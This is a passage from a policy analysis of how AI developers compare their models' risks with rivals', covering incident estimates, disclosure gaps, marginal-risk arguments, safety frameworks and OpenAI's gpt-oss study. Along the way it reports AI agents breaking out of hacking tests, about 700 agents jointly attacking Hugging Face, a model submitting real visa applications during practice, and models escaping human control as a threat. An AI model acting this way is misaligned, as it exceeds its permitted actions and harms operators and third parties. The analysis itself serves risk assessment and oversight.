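The two companies' users may differ because companies sell to different people. Skilled attackers might account for one in 100,000 of the rival's sessions but one in 10,000 of the company's, because the company's product is free. If only these attackers cause incidents, an estimate of thirty incidents based on the rival's rate rises to 300.

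Differences in safeguards can matter even more. OpenAI's hundredfold difference came from changing only the instructions and software around the model. If the rival achieved its clean record with equally effective protections, and the company released a similar model without them, the thirty could become 3,000.

Full detection is the least realistic assumption. For an incident to appear in the public record, the victim or the developer has to notice it, somebody has to trace it to the right model, and somebody has to publish it. If the chances of these three steps are 50%, 50% and 40%, one incident in ten becomes known. The upper bound is then 30 incidents per million sessions instead of three.

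Anthropic's review shows how wrong the calculation can be. Before the review, the company knew of no break-ins in the 141,006 runs, so the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 21 per million. The review found six break-ins, or 43 per million. It covered only hacking tests. According to Hoefer, Anthropic disclosed in October that a model practising on a copy of a US government form had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the real website in May and August.

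The sessions may not be independent either. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face together after sharing what they had learned. If agents can influence one another in groups of 1,000, a million clean sessions amount to only 1,000 independent trials. The company could still see up to thirty incidents in ten million sessions, but each might involve hundreds of agents.

A company that wants to rely on a rival's clean record should therefore find out how the rival looked for incidents. "We reviewed 141,006 runs and found none" would be useful evidence about those runs. "We are not aware of any" would be weaker evidence, because Anthropic could have said the same on 20 July.

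## What companies do not disclose

A company can usually learn how a rival tested its model and looked for incidents only from public documents, which leave out much of what the company needs to know.

### What the public documents cover

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the latest edition of an annual scorecard of what AI developers publish. It scored 13 companies on 100 questions, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data. The average score was 41. The table shows, for nine of the companies, the share of questions answered well enough in each of four areas.

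| Company and model | How the model is built | Properties of the training data | Risks | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude 4) | 25% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| OpenAI (o3) | 0% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Amazon (Nova Premier) | 0% | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Google (Gemini 2.5) | 0% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| DeepSeek (R1) | 75% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Meta (Llama 4) | 75% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Alibaba (Qwen 3) | 75% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
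| Mistral (Medium 3) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| xAI (Grok 3) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 companies | 38% | 15% | 32% | 37% |

Each area has only four or five questions, so one answer changes a company's score by 20 or 25 points, but the pattern is clear. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which release their models' parameters, explain most of how those models are built but little about their dangers. Anthropic and OpenAI do the opposite. A competitor can examine the architecture of Llama 4 or read about OpenAI's risk tests of o3, but it can't do both for any one model in the table.

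The questions about how a model is built include whether it derives from another model. If a company doesn't answer, a competitor may not know that its closed model was distilled from another. None of the 13 companies disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, and none published enough for outsiders to repeat its safeguard tests. IBM scored 95 out of 100 overall, which suggests that a company can disclose nearly all of this information. But IBM's model was much less capable than the leading models, so it probably had less to lose by helping competitors.

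The average was 58 in 2024, but the fall is hard to interpret because 55 of the 100 questions are new and only 9 are unchanged. Also, seven companies sent in their own reports, down from 14, and the researchers had to search for information on the other six. Some companies did stop disclosing things they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, for example, gave the computing power used to train its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The models date from about May 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of practice since the Code took effect.

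The Index has less information on some of the evidence that matters most in a comparison. Results for GPT-6 Astra with safeguards off are public because OpenAI gave AISI access and AISI published its findings. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*), so a competitor had no matching pre-release AISI result for that model.

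Tests that a company ran but left out are even harder to learn about. Suppose a company tries 20 versions of a hacking test and its model succeeds in breaking in on three of them. If the company publishes one version at random, there is an 85% chance that the model will look harmless to readers. If the company chooses which version to publish, it can guarantee that result. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators learn about conflicting internal results even at the lowest level of disclosure, but readers of a system card have no assurance that they will be told about them.

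Internal models may not appear in public documents. In July 2026, outsiders learned what OpenAI's unreleased research model could do because it had helped break into Hugging Face.

### Short, late and missing system cards

System cards vary widely in what they cover. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared the documentation of five developers' models. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety tests, Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 had the most detailed reporting on agents, and Meta's for Llama 4 emphasised topics including the environmental footprint. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) found that such differences make companies very difficult to compare, and that most cards omit the security controls around the model, such as isolation, logging and limits on use. Several of the summer's incidents happened because such controls failed.

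Some documents mention a safety review without giving its results. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash in December 2024, its blog post described a review by an internal safety committee, but *EvalCards* (2025) reports that the post gave no concrete findings and no account of the tests behind the review.

Other model cards were published late or not at all. Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card about six weeks later. A six-week delay is serious for a competitor that plans to launch within two months, because it may finish its own tests before it can read the card.

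Companies haven't reliably kept their promises to publish either. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) credited only 5 of 16 companies with reporting their safety evaluations. Of the 20 companies that promised at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a safety framework, 8 hadn't done so by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

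*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a way to score how completely companies report their tests. It warns that a high score reflects thorough documentation, not rigorous testing. A company could score highly by describing every detail of a test that was far too easy.

### When secrecy has a safety reason

In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR study internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

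Safety is a plausible reason for the redactions. If the evidence shows which uses of AI make research faster, publishing it could help every developer move faster, including those with weak safeguards. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive counted. When a committee of the British parliament asked for the full text, Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). White called the material commercially sensitive and useful to other developers, and accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify.

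The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. The danger of speeding up competitors is a reason not to publish evidence, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a parliament or regulator that can protect it.

An earlier omission is harder to defend on safety grounds. In August, Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Publishing that sentence would hardly help a competitor build anything. The public wording wasn't false, since Anthropic thought its estimate was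 more likely too high than too low, but it was more reassuring than the private wording. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

An outside assessor can at least tell readers whether the missing information matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. In November, METR had to state the opposite about Anthropic. Competitors can't see the redacted evidence in either case, but they know how far they can check the conclusions themselves.

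### Is silence bad news?

When a rival publishes no result for some risk, readers can sometimes infer that the result was bad, since a company with a good result would have published it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed when this inference is valid.

Suppose four companies test how often attackers get past their safeguards, and the rates are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Customers know these four rates but not which company has which. If no company publishes, customers assume the average, 25%, for each, so the companies at 10% and 20% gain by publishing. Customers then assume 35% for the two silent companies, so the one at 30% publishes too. Only the company at 40% stays silent, and customers can infer its rate because it is the only one left.

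The argument needs five premises:

1. The company has run the test, and readers know that it has.
2. Publishing the result costs the company nothing.
3. The company can withhold the result but can't falsify it.
4. The company wants its model to look as safe as possible.
5. Readers notice the silence and draw the right conclusion.

Readers often don't know whether a company ran a test. Few rules outside the Code specify which tests a company must run, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found the commitments in companies' own frameworks too vague for anyone to tell whether the companies had kept them. The median framework scored 18% against established risk management practice, and the best scored 34%.

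Publishing results also carries risks. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out that detailed transcripts could reveal facts about pathogens or weak points in a safeguard, and Anthropic's redactions show that results can contain trade secrets. These risks come mostly from the details. A virology test score alone gives an attacker very little, so a company needs another reason to withhold even the score.

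Outsiders usually can't verify what a company does publish, because they can't repeat the tests. A company with a dangerous model could run a weak test and publish a reassuring score instead of staying silent.

Not every company wants its model to look harmless. Skill at finding software flaws is dangerous, but security teams pay for it, so a high score can help sell the model. Many customers also never read a system card. In the Transparency Index, companies that sell mainly to businesses scored well above those that sell to consumers. This may be because business customers ask more questions, though Wan and colleagues didn't test this.

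How much a silence reveals depends on how likely each kind of company is to stay silent. Suppose 20% of comparable models would do badly in a fair test. If companies publish 90% of good results and 30% of bad ones, the chance that a silent company's result is bad is

0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 64%

That is a strong warning, but the table shows that it weakens quickly if companies keep 60% of their good results secret for other reasons, or if half the companies never ran the test. For a company that hasn't run the test, "bad" means that its model would have done badly on it.

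| Assumption | Silent if good | Silent if bad | Chance of a bad result, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies test, and few hide good results | 10% | 70% | 64% |
| All companies test, but many hide good results | 60% | 70% | 23% |
| Half never test, and few hide good results | 55% | 85% | 28% |
| Half never test, and many hide good results | 80% | 85% | 21% |

In the last row, a company's silence is almost no evidence of whether its model is dangerous. A reassuring result can be nearly as uninformative. If 60% of companies with dangerous models published a reassuring result from a weak test, and 90% of companies with safe models also published a reassuring result, seeing one would lower the chance that a model is dangerous only from 20% to 14%.

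A missing result is most informative when the company has clearly run the test and could easily publish the score. Suppose a developer has reported the same jailbreak test for five models and omits it for the sixth, while the rest of the model card stays the same. A competitor should suspect that the sixth model did worse, although the developer may have replaced a test that had become too easy. The competitor should run the test on its own model, as in every row of the table, because a missing result never makes a problem less likely.

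### How the exemption can thin out the public record

When a provider skips the public summary of a Model Report because the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", companies that later look for evidence may find less of it. For example, if providers release ten models in a year and skip the summaries for six that qualify, a company that surveys that year's models finds four summaries instead of ten.

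Those four would mostly concern models that are stronger than their predecessors or risky in a new way. The survey would therefore miss much of the evidence about cheap, ordinary models, such as whether their filters work in daily use. Outsiders also couldn't see which models depend on which references. If a reference lost its status after an attack, the developer would know which of its newer models relied on that reference, but customers and competitors might not.

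The effect may be modest, because signatories only have to publish summaries as far as necessary, and a company can still issue a system card for an exempt model. A missing summary also rarely deprives a competitor of a reference model, since the visibility condition already rules out most rivals' models. It mainly affects market analyses and anyone who wants to check a provider's claims.

Even when companies do not publish these details, the AI Office receives the full Model Report, including the justification for the comparison. This helps oversight because the Office can see every link in a chain of references and, after an incident with one model, can ask what happened to the models that relied on it for comparison. But the Office had a team of 36 when enforcement began, by Stan's count, and Martino Lena points out that the Code largely lets providers decide what is relevant enough to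 disclose. The next company also has to do its market analysis without those reports. Publishing the name of the reference model, the risk concerned and the two sets of benchmark scores would restore much of the lost evidence and give away few secrets.

### Ways to fill the gap

The AI Office sees the most, since it receives every Signatory's Model Reports. Article 78 of the AI Act obliges the Commission to protect the trade secrets and confidential business information it obtains, so it can't pass one provider's report to another. But the article expressly allows for "the dissemination of warnings". If three Model Reports described agents that had escaped from a test environment by the same route, the Office could warn all providers about the route without naming the three. Some providers might still guess which three they were, because there are so few frontier developers.

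The Office could also use its power to demand documents and ask every provider whether it has tested for the problem. Martino Lena proposes that the Office keep a public list of the judgement calls involved in developing and testing a model, such as how to count refusals and when to stop testing, and that providers state what they decided on each. A competitor could then see whether two scores were based on the same choices. The proposal wouldn't reveal tests that a provider had left out altogether.

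Developers can also share evidence directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in March 2025 that all its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had signed an agreement to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI. This is probably the best channel for a new jailbreak, because publishing it would help attackers, and because prompts that work on one company's model often work on others. However, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers weren't part of the agreement, and outsiders can't see how much the members share. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* credited 9 of 16 companies with sharing information with one another, but the credit doesn't show whether they shared their worst results.

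Assessors who work inside a company can find what it did not disclose. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, but the assessors publish independently.

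METR now works inside both companies. In principle, it could run the same test on both companies' models and report only whether the newer one was more capable, so neither company would have to show the other anything. That would be much better evidence than two system cards, but it probably wouldn't make a rival's model a valid reference under the Code, which requires the Signatory itself to have visibility.

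An assessor who depends on a company for access may also hesitate to criticise it. At a workshop in July 2026, the AI Office presented a proposal for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, states that evaluators should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Companies also choose which assessors get access. Anthropic announced its embedded assessors about a month after declining to give AISI its latest model.

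Laws can require some disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and material whose publication would endanger public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can, and keep the full text for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. As Stelling and colleagues note, fines can reach $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for companies this large.

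These rules partly restore two premises of the argument from silence, because they make missing assessments easy to notice and false ones illegal. They also offset part of the Code's exemption, since a developer that doesn't have to publish a summary for a model in Europe may still have to publish a report on it in California. But SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A small model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is a likely candidate for "similarly safe" status, and its developer might not have to publish a report in either place.

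### What competition law allows

EU competition law also limits what competitors can share with each other. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition, and exchanging commercially sensitive information can be enough to breach it. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

A good purpose does not by itself excuse an agreement between competitors. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. (Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel.) The carmakers had held technical meetings about a technology that reduces pollution. The Commission objected to their using the meetings to assure one another that none would exceed the legal minimum, but it did not object to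 all of their cooperation.

AI developers could make the same mistake. A developer that warns others that a prompt gets past its filters, and may get past theirs, helps them protect the public and reveals little about its own business. A developer that tells them its next model solves 80% of a set of hacking tasks and comes out in March reveals its progress and launch date, which the others could use to decide how hard to compete. An agreement that no developer will test more thoroughly than the others would be worse still, and would resemble the carmakers' case.

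The companies can reduce the legal risk by sharing only what the others need to fix the problem, and by keeping it away from staff who set prices or plan launches. For capability scores, they can send the results to an independent body that returns only combined figures. This protects competition but removes some of the detail needed to compare models. A company can learn from an average across five models that frontier models are getting better at hacking, but not whether its own model is more dangerous than a particular competitor's.

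## Whether a rival's risk can justify one's own

Suppose a company finds that its new model gives novices about as much help with a biological weapon as an open-weight model that anyone can download. The company might conclude that its model is about as risky as the open one, or that its model's risk is acceptable because the open one is already available.

Good tests can support the first conclusion, in which the other model serves as evidence. The second conclusion, in which it serves as a justification, needs premises that no test of the two models can supply. The difference matters most when the open model is dangerous. The comparison is then evidence that the new model is dangerous too, but under the second conclusion the same finding becomes a reason to release it.

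The Code's reference-model test uses the other model as evidence, because a company can't choose a reference model if it has reasonable grounds to think that model's risk is unacceptable. The argument that a rival's risk justifies one's own is usually called "marginal risk".

### The case for marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) made the best-known case for measuring it. Open models can give accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics, but so can the internet. Evidence that a model provides this information is therefore not enough to show that the model makes an attack more likely.

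They proposed six steps for assessing a misuse risk:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When they applied these steps to seven earlier studies, on dangers ranging from phishing to biological weapons, they found six incomplete. Those six hadn't established an increase in risk, but this didn't prove that the risks were small.

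The method can also identify serious risks. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added considerably to the problem of fake sexual images, because people can retrain an image model to depict a specific person, run it on a laptop and easily get around its safeguards. They judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too. That second judgement is now out of date. It depended on the assumption that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, and that assumption is hard to maintain after GPT-6 Astra took over AISI's hardened network.

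Marginal risk also has a practical advantage. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so a company can compare two models much more easily than it can estimate the total risk from either. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that companies usually set limits on the increase in risk caused by AI, at least where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks.

More recent work accepts this idea with qualifications. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an open model that merely repeats capabilities available cheaply elsewhere adds minimal risk. But comparing models on release day can't establish how much harm will follow, because users may later fine-tune away the model's protections. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) states that it is still unclear how much risk open models will add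 compared with closed ones.

Kapoor and colleagues didn't offer their method as a complete basis for release decisions. It doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### What the justification assumes

To get from "a similar model is already available" to "our model's risk is acceptable", a company needs four premises:

1. People who want to do harm can really get the other model, with the same abilities and safeguards that are no stronger.
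2. They would use it if the company's model refused to help them.
3. The other model will stay available.
4. The level of risk with that model available is itself acceptable.

The first premise is hard to establish for a rival's closed model, though much easier for an open-weight one. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), points out that a company can overestimate a rival's capabilities or overlook some of its safeguards. Either mistake could lead the company to weaken its own protections without good reason, and competitive pressure makes both more likely. Companies struggle to judge even their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

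For the second premise, Williams and colleagues list three conditions. People who want to do harm must know about the riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. If the riskier model is an open one, someone used to a chat app may not have the hardware or skill to run it. Suppose the company's chatbot refuses 100 people a year who ask for help with an attack, and 40 of them would find and run the open model instead. If the company drops its refusals because the open model exists, it helps 60 people who would otherwise have got no help. The third condition is the least likely to hold, because one model may be better at planning and the other at writing code.

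The third premise depends on how the other developer released its model. An open-weight model stays available, but the developer of a closed model can improve its filters or withdraw it. Suppose a company releases open weights because a rival's closed model is badly protected, and the rival fixes its filters a month later. The company's permanently available model is then the main source of the risk.

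Comparing the two models cannot establish the fourth premise. *marginal risk is bs*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, describes a hypothetical biology laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance of causing a pandemic each month. Its staff learn that another laboratory is just as careless. This doesn't make their own conduct acceptable, and together the two laboratories expose the public to a monthly risk of almost 2%. Williams and colleagues likewise find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had caused more deaths.

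EU railway rules allow comparison with an existing system as a way to justify risk, but a new signalling system normally replaces the old one. A new AI model usually joins the older models on the market, so it can add to the total risk even if it is as safe as its predecessor.

Comparison with rivals also changes the point at which a company decides what risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order, in which an organisation sets its criteria while planning, then analyses the risk and judges it against those criteria. A criterion of "no worse than what is available" loosens whenever someone else releases a more dangerous model.

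### Small increases that add up

Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% a year, and ten releases in a row each raise it by 20%. The yearly risk is then

1% × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2%

The first rate means one such attack per century on average, and the second means one about every 16 years. Each company could still have reported that its model increased the risk by only a fifth over the previous model.

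| Release | Yearly risk afterwards | Added by this release |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.20% | 0.20 points |
| Fourth | 2.07% | 0.35 points |
| Seventh | 3.58% | 0.60 points |
| Tenth | 6.19% | 1.03 points |

The tenth release alone adds about as much risk as there was at the start. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. A limit of 0.3 percentage points per release would stop the fourth model in the table, but not ten models that each add 0.2 points and together take the risk to 3%.

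A company can also make each increase look smaller by releasing models more often. Two releases that each raise the risk by 9.5% have almost the same effect as one that raises it by 20%. The newsletter post adds that the problem grows with the number of companies, since ten companies that each increase the risk by 1% a month together increase it by about 10%.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily make the total risk grow exponentially, and calls the practice a "slippery slope" for open-weight releases. Risk can rise in the same way along a chain of reference models. This growth isn't inevitable, because new models may also help defenders, and the 20% here is only an assumption. But comparing each model with the last one wouldn't show whether the total risk was rising.

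### Several equivalent models

Suppose the yearly risk is 1% if no sufficiently capable model is available to attackers, and 5% if they can download at least one. Five companies release equivalent open-weight models. If any one company had withheld its model, the risk would still be 5%, so each can truthfully say that its model adds nothing. But the risk would be 1% if all five had withheld their models, so together the models add four percentage points of risk for which no company accepts responsibility.

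If the releases came one after another, the first company added all four points. But it may have gone ahead because it expected the others to follow. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises the possibility that if companies count the models they expect from competitors, each will behave recklessly partly because it thinks the others will.

Williams and colleagues compare the problem to that of a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have become ill even if that operator had taken precautions. In some jurisdictions, courts would hold all five operators liable anyway. Williams and colleagues don't claim to have settled how courts would treat AI developers.

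A commenter on the newsletter post gave a more extreme example. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligence that could kill everyone, and the first one built has a 90% chance of not being aligned well enough to prevent this. The chance of catastrophe is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two, and 89.3% with three. The third developer adds only 2.9 points, much less than a third of the total. The post's author had suggested that one developer's share couldn't be so small, and accepted the correction.

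The correction is arithmetically right, but it also shows why marginal risk is a poor measure of responsibility. Any of the three developers can treat itself as the third. If all of them do, their marginal risks add up to 8.6 of the 89.3 points. An equal split would give each developer 29.8 points.

Accidents and loss of control are different, because they don't depend on a criminal who chooses one model over another. If five models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 4.9%, and each model adds nearly its full 1%. Williams and colleagues think the real chance could be higher, since escaped models might strengthen each other's harmful behaviour. Harm to ordinary users also grows with the number of people exposed. If a chatbot encourages a vulnerable person's delusions, an equally bad chatbot elsewhere does little to reduce the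 harm.

### Fixed baselines and joint limits

Developers can keep track of small increases in risk by measuring them all from the same starting point. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers don't consistently say which baseline they use, and recommends that they do.

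With a fixed baseline, the company behind the tenth release would have to report that the risk was 5.2 points above the original 1%, and each of the five equivalent models would count as adding four points instead of none.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows how to estimate such a baseline. The first step is to estimate the risk in each scenario without language models, using historical rates, past incidents and expert reviews. The second is to estimate how much the models add. The method works less well for loss of control, because people can't lose control of an AI model that doesn't exist. Since that risk has no such baseline, a company has to judge it in absolute terms.

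A drawback of a fixed baseline is that it counts the same harm several times. The five companies would report 20 points between them, although their models together add only four. Suppose society's limit is 3% and existing open models have already pushed the risk to 5%. A sixth equivalent model might do a lot of good without making an attack any more likely, but a strict fixed baseline would forbid it. Stelling and colleagues report a similar concern from the Frontier Model Forum, that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if their competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

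This is a fair objection, but it helps only the sixth company, and only if the first three premises hold. By raising it, the company also concedes that the risk is already too high, so it can't present the situation as acceptable. At most, it can argue that holding back its own model wouldn't help.

A regulator could deal with the problem more directly by setting a joint limit on the total risk, say 2% a year, and counting every company's releases against it. In the first example, this would stop the fourth release. But somebody would have to estimate the total and decide who may use the remaining allowance, and companies that divided it among themselves could breach competition law. The regulator would also have to act before the total reached the limit, because it couldn't recall open-weight models afterwards. The paper on baselines therefore recommends that developers prepare to reduce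 the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

### What company frameworks allow

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred in them, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

| Company and date of framework | What another model can affect | Conditions or limits |
|---|---|---|
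| OpenAI, April 2025 | The safeguards it requires, if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable ones | No meaningful increase in overall risk, a public statement, and safeguards that stay stronger than the other developer's |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | The safeguards it requires, if another developer passes a capability threshold without equivalent ones, or is about to | Acknowledging the overall risk and pressing the US government to act |
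| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The recommended security level, if public models with similar capabilities have weaker security | The capabilities must not be meaningfully different |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a model counts as a critical risk | It counts only if the threat scenario wouldn't occur without this particular model |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | The assessment of how much a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models | One part of a wider risk assessment |
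| Amazon, February 2025 | The assessment of how much a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models | The increase must be "material" |

OpenAI's clause has the strictest conditions, and the company must also rigorously confirm what the other developer has done. But a promise to stay more protective than the weakest competitor would still let it weaken its safeguards considerably. If OpenAI's filters stopped 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 50%, OpenAI could lower its own figure to 55% and keep that promise. Nine times as many dangerous requests would then get through. The condition on overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI itself would judge whether the increase in risk was meaningful.

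Anthropic's clause could apply before the other model existed, because a competitor only had to be on track to pass the threshold imminently. The company's first policy, from 2023, allowed this kind of reasoning only in an extreme emergency and after consulting governments, but Anthropic broadened the clause in October 2024.

Meta's definition has a problem when five models are equivalent and any one of them would enable an attack. The attack doesn't depend on a particular model, so on a literal reading none of them is a critical risk. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

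Microsoft's clause is less direct because it concerns how the company assesses capabilities, not the strength of safeguards. It could still have a similar effect, because after a strong open-weight release the same Microsoft model would add less to the available tools, and the company might place it at a lower risk level.

Google DeepMind's clause is easier to defend because it concerns theft, and strong security for a model achieves little if thieves can get equivalent capabilities elsewhere. The framework says more broadly that some measures have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

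In their evaluation of 12 frameworks, first published in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues criticised such clauses because if one company weakens its safeguards, the standard for others falls too, and the whole industry could gradually become less careful. They lowered Google DeepMind's score for defining its risk tolerance partly because its September 2025 framework allowed comparisons with competitors. They thought the previous version had no such provision, but Williams and colleagues quote a sentence from that version which made the adoption of its protocols depend partly on other organisations.

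In February 2026, Anthropic published a third version of its policy, which removed its unilateral commitments to pause. A unilateral commitment binds a company whatever its rivals do, so without one, rivals' conduct can have more influence on whether the company pauses. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining its reasons at length, unlike companies that weakened their frameworks without explanation.

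### OpenAI's study before releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI used both kinds of reasoning when it decided to publish the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, its researchers simulated an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time. They trained one version of the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. They trained others for biology, with access to a web browser, and for hacking, with 264 practice challenges.

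In biology, they compared the retrained gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's o3 that didn't refuse requests, and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with browsing.

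The training made little difference to hacking performance, and every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3's level. None of the models completed any of the simulated networks without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional hacking challenges.

The comparison with o3 served mainly as evidence. OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below its "High" capability level, so a model weaker than o3 was probably below it too. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reached the same conclusion after reviewing the tests of the retrained versions.

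The comparison with the open-weight models supported the other argument, that releasing gpt-oss would change little. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

OpenAI could argue both that gpt-oss had not reached the High level and that similar open models existed. If gpt-oss had reached that level, the second argument would have been a much weaker reason to release it, because the similar models might have been too dangerous as well.

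The researchers acknowledge several weaknesses. They didn't retrain the other open models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could do with them. This errs on the side of caution, because it makes the added risk of gpt-oss look larger than it was. Some of their results were also uncertain by several percentage points, and most of the biology tests substituted harmless tasks for dangerous ones.

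The reassuring conclusion has two further problems. The unrestricted o3 was meant to show the most help an attacker could get from the public version by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. Real attackers would often get less, so a model slightly weaker than the unrestricted o3 could still give them more help than they had before. Similar scores on most tests also don't rule out an important increase on one. Both the original and the retrained gpt-oss did significantly better than the other open models at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. If attackers usually fail at that stage, this advantage could matter more than equal scores elsewhere, even though the models still fell well short of human experts at finding errors in protocols.

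The baseline also moved during the study. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for the tests with SecureBio. If a company waits a few months before releasing an open model, the model may add less risk even though it hasn't changed. The researchers warned that a series of open releases could push capabilities to dangerous levels without any single large step, and that developers should therefore also consider absolute risk.

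### What the Code allows

The Code does not state whether a company may accept a risk because a rival's model already poses it. Commitment 4, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, requires a Signatory to determine whether the systemic risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable. On the more natural reading, an attack carried out with a company's model stems from that model, whatever else the attacker could have used. A company could instead argue that the attack doesn't stem from its model if the attacker would otherwise have used another one.

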